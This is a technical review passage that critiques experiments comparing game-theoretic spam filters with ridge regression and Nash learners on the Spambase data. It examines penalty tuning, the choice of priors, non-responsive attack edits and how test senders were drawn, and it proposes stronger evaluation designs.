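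Guo and colleagues used a similar design in 2021 but left out the minimax strategy. Ten times, they randomly drew separate training and test sets of 500 messages from Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails. They used the quadratic game, with a weight of 0.1 on each of the learner's prediction errors. For each test, they drew 500 values of the sender's cost weights c_d from the prior and altered the test messages accordingly. The prior was a Gaussian, gamma or lognormal distribution, and they varied its parameters one at a time.

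They compared four learners:

| Learner | What it assumes about c_d | How it finds its weights |
|---|---|---|
| New method | The full prior | Minimises the expected cost after the sender responds, which gives the commitment solution |
| 2013 method of Großhans and colleagues | The full prior | 20 rounds of approximate best responses |
| Nash | The mean of the prior | The same 20 rounds |
| Ridge regression | Nothing | Ordinary fitting, with a tuned penalty |

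The experiments measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predictions, with spam labelled 1 and legitimate mail 0. The paper plots these errors but does not give their values. The new method had the lowest error overall, and its advantage was clearest when the prior had a large mean or variance. Nash and ridge regression did relatively well when the variance was low and badly when it was high. This fits the theory, since a learner that replaces the prior with its mean loses little when all senders are nearly alike.

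Several features of the design, including the ridge penalty, make the size of this advantage hard to interpret. Multiplying the learner's loss in the game by 10 gives the sum of squared errors plus 10‖w‖², but Guo and colleagues tuned the penalty for ridge regression only over 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The game-based learners therefore penalized large weights at least ten times as strongly. Since smaller weights limit how much an edit can change the prediction, ridge regression with a penalty of 10 might have closed some of the gap.

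The comparison with the Nash learner does not have this problem, but it changes several things at once, because the new method averages over types, solves a different problem and uses a different algorithm. The Nash learner also relies on an approximate procedure that may not converge, which could partly explain its failures at high variance. The 2013 method and the Nash learner differ only in whether they use the full prior or its mean, so they are the best pair for measuring the value of the prior. Guo and colleagues don't rank these two in their discussion of the results.

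The priors also cause problems. With a gamma or lognormal prior, the parameters that raise the variance also raise the mean. If the logarithm of c has mean 1, for example, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the mean of c from about 4.5 to about 20. Ridge regression could then do badly because the senders are more determined rather than more varied. A Gaussian prior can vary the mean and variance separately, but it gives some senders negative cost weights (about 16% of draws when the mean and standard deviation are both 1). A sender with a negative weight gains by moving the prediction away from his target, and if c‖w‖² is below −1 he has no best response, because ever larger edits keep reducing his cost. Guo and colleagues do not mention discarding such draws.

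### An attack aimed at a different filter

In the 2021 test, Guo and colleagues computed one solution from the training set and another from the test set, then took the learner's weights from the first and the sender's edits from the second. The edits were therefore best responses to weights fitted to the test messages, not to the weights of any learner in the comparison.

This is defensible for a simultaneous game, in which the sender cannot see the filter and has to predict it from his own data. But it is a poor test of a commitment solution, which is meant to do well after the sender has seen the weights. It can also hide a filter's weakness, as the one-message game shows. Suppose c is 0 or 2 with equal probability, λ = 0.1, and the sender either responds to each learner's actual weight or always responds to the commitment weight of 0.805. The error below excludes the penalty on weights,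 as in the spam test.

| Learner | Weight | RMSE if the sender responds to 0.805 | RMSE if the sender responds to this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.805 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ridge regression | 0.909 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Bayesian equilibrium | 1.015 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Nash, using the mean of c | 1.574 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Against the fixed edits, the Nash weight looks slightly better than the commitment weight, but it is by far the worst of the four when the sender can respond to it. The fixed edits don't reveal this harm because a sender who expects a weight of 0.805 shrinks the input less than one who knows the weight is 1.574. Guo and colleagues' new method came out ahead even without a responsive sender, so the spam data did not reproduce this reversal. But their figures may misstate how the learners would compare if senders could probe them.

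*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) uses the more demanding design on data about 4,898 wines. The adversary observes the fitted weights and then alters the test set in response. However, the game-playing learner knows the adversary's exact costs, which is the information it is least likely to have in practice.

### Testing the prior itself

Even with fully responsive senders, the 2021 experiment could not have shown whether a provider's beliefs about spammers are accurate, because Guo and colleagues drew the test senders from the learner's own prior, q. A method that correctly minimises expected cost under q should do well on average against senders drawn from q. If it didn't, the likely explanations would be a faulty algorithm or too few training messages. The experiment is a reasonable check for both problems, and it also gives some idea of how much the choice of method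 matters.

A wrong prior can change which method does better. In the one-message game, the commitment weight of 0.805 gives a lower expected cost than ridge regression (0.295 compared with 0.303) if half the senders are active, as the learner believes. If every sender is inactive, ridge regression gives the lower expected cost (0.091 compared with 0.103). A test that always draws senders in the assumed proportions would not show this reversal.

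The 2012 and 2021 experiments did not try the method on a neural network, and their simulated senders all had the cost function that the learner assumed. A simple improvement would be to give the learner one prior and draw the test senders from another, for instance with different targets z or a penalty that makes some words harder to change than others. Random splits of Spambase also remove any real change over time, so all the differences between training and test mail, apart from chance, came from the simulation. A stronger test would form the learner's prior from one year's campaigns in a dated collection, fit the filter, and test it on the next year's mail. Only a trial on live mail, however, could show how senders respond to the new filter.
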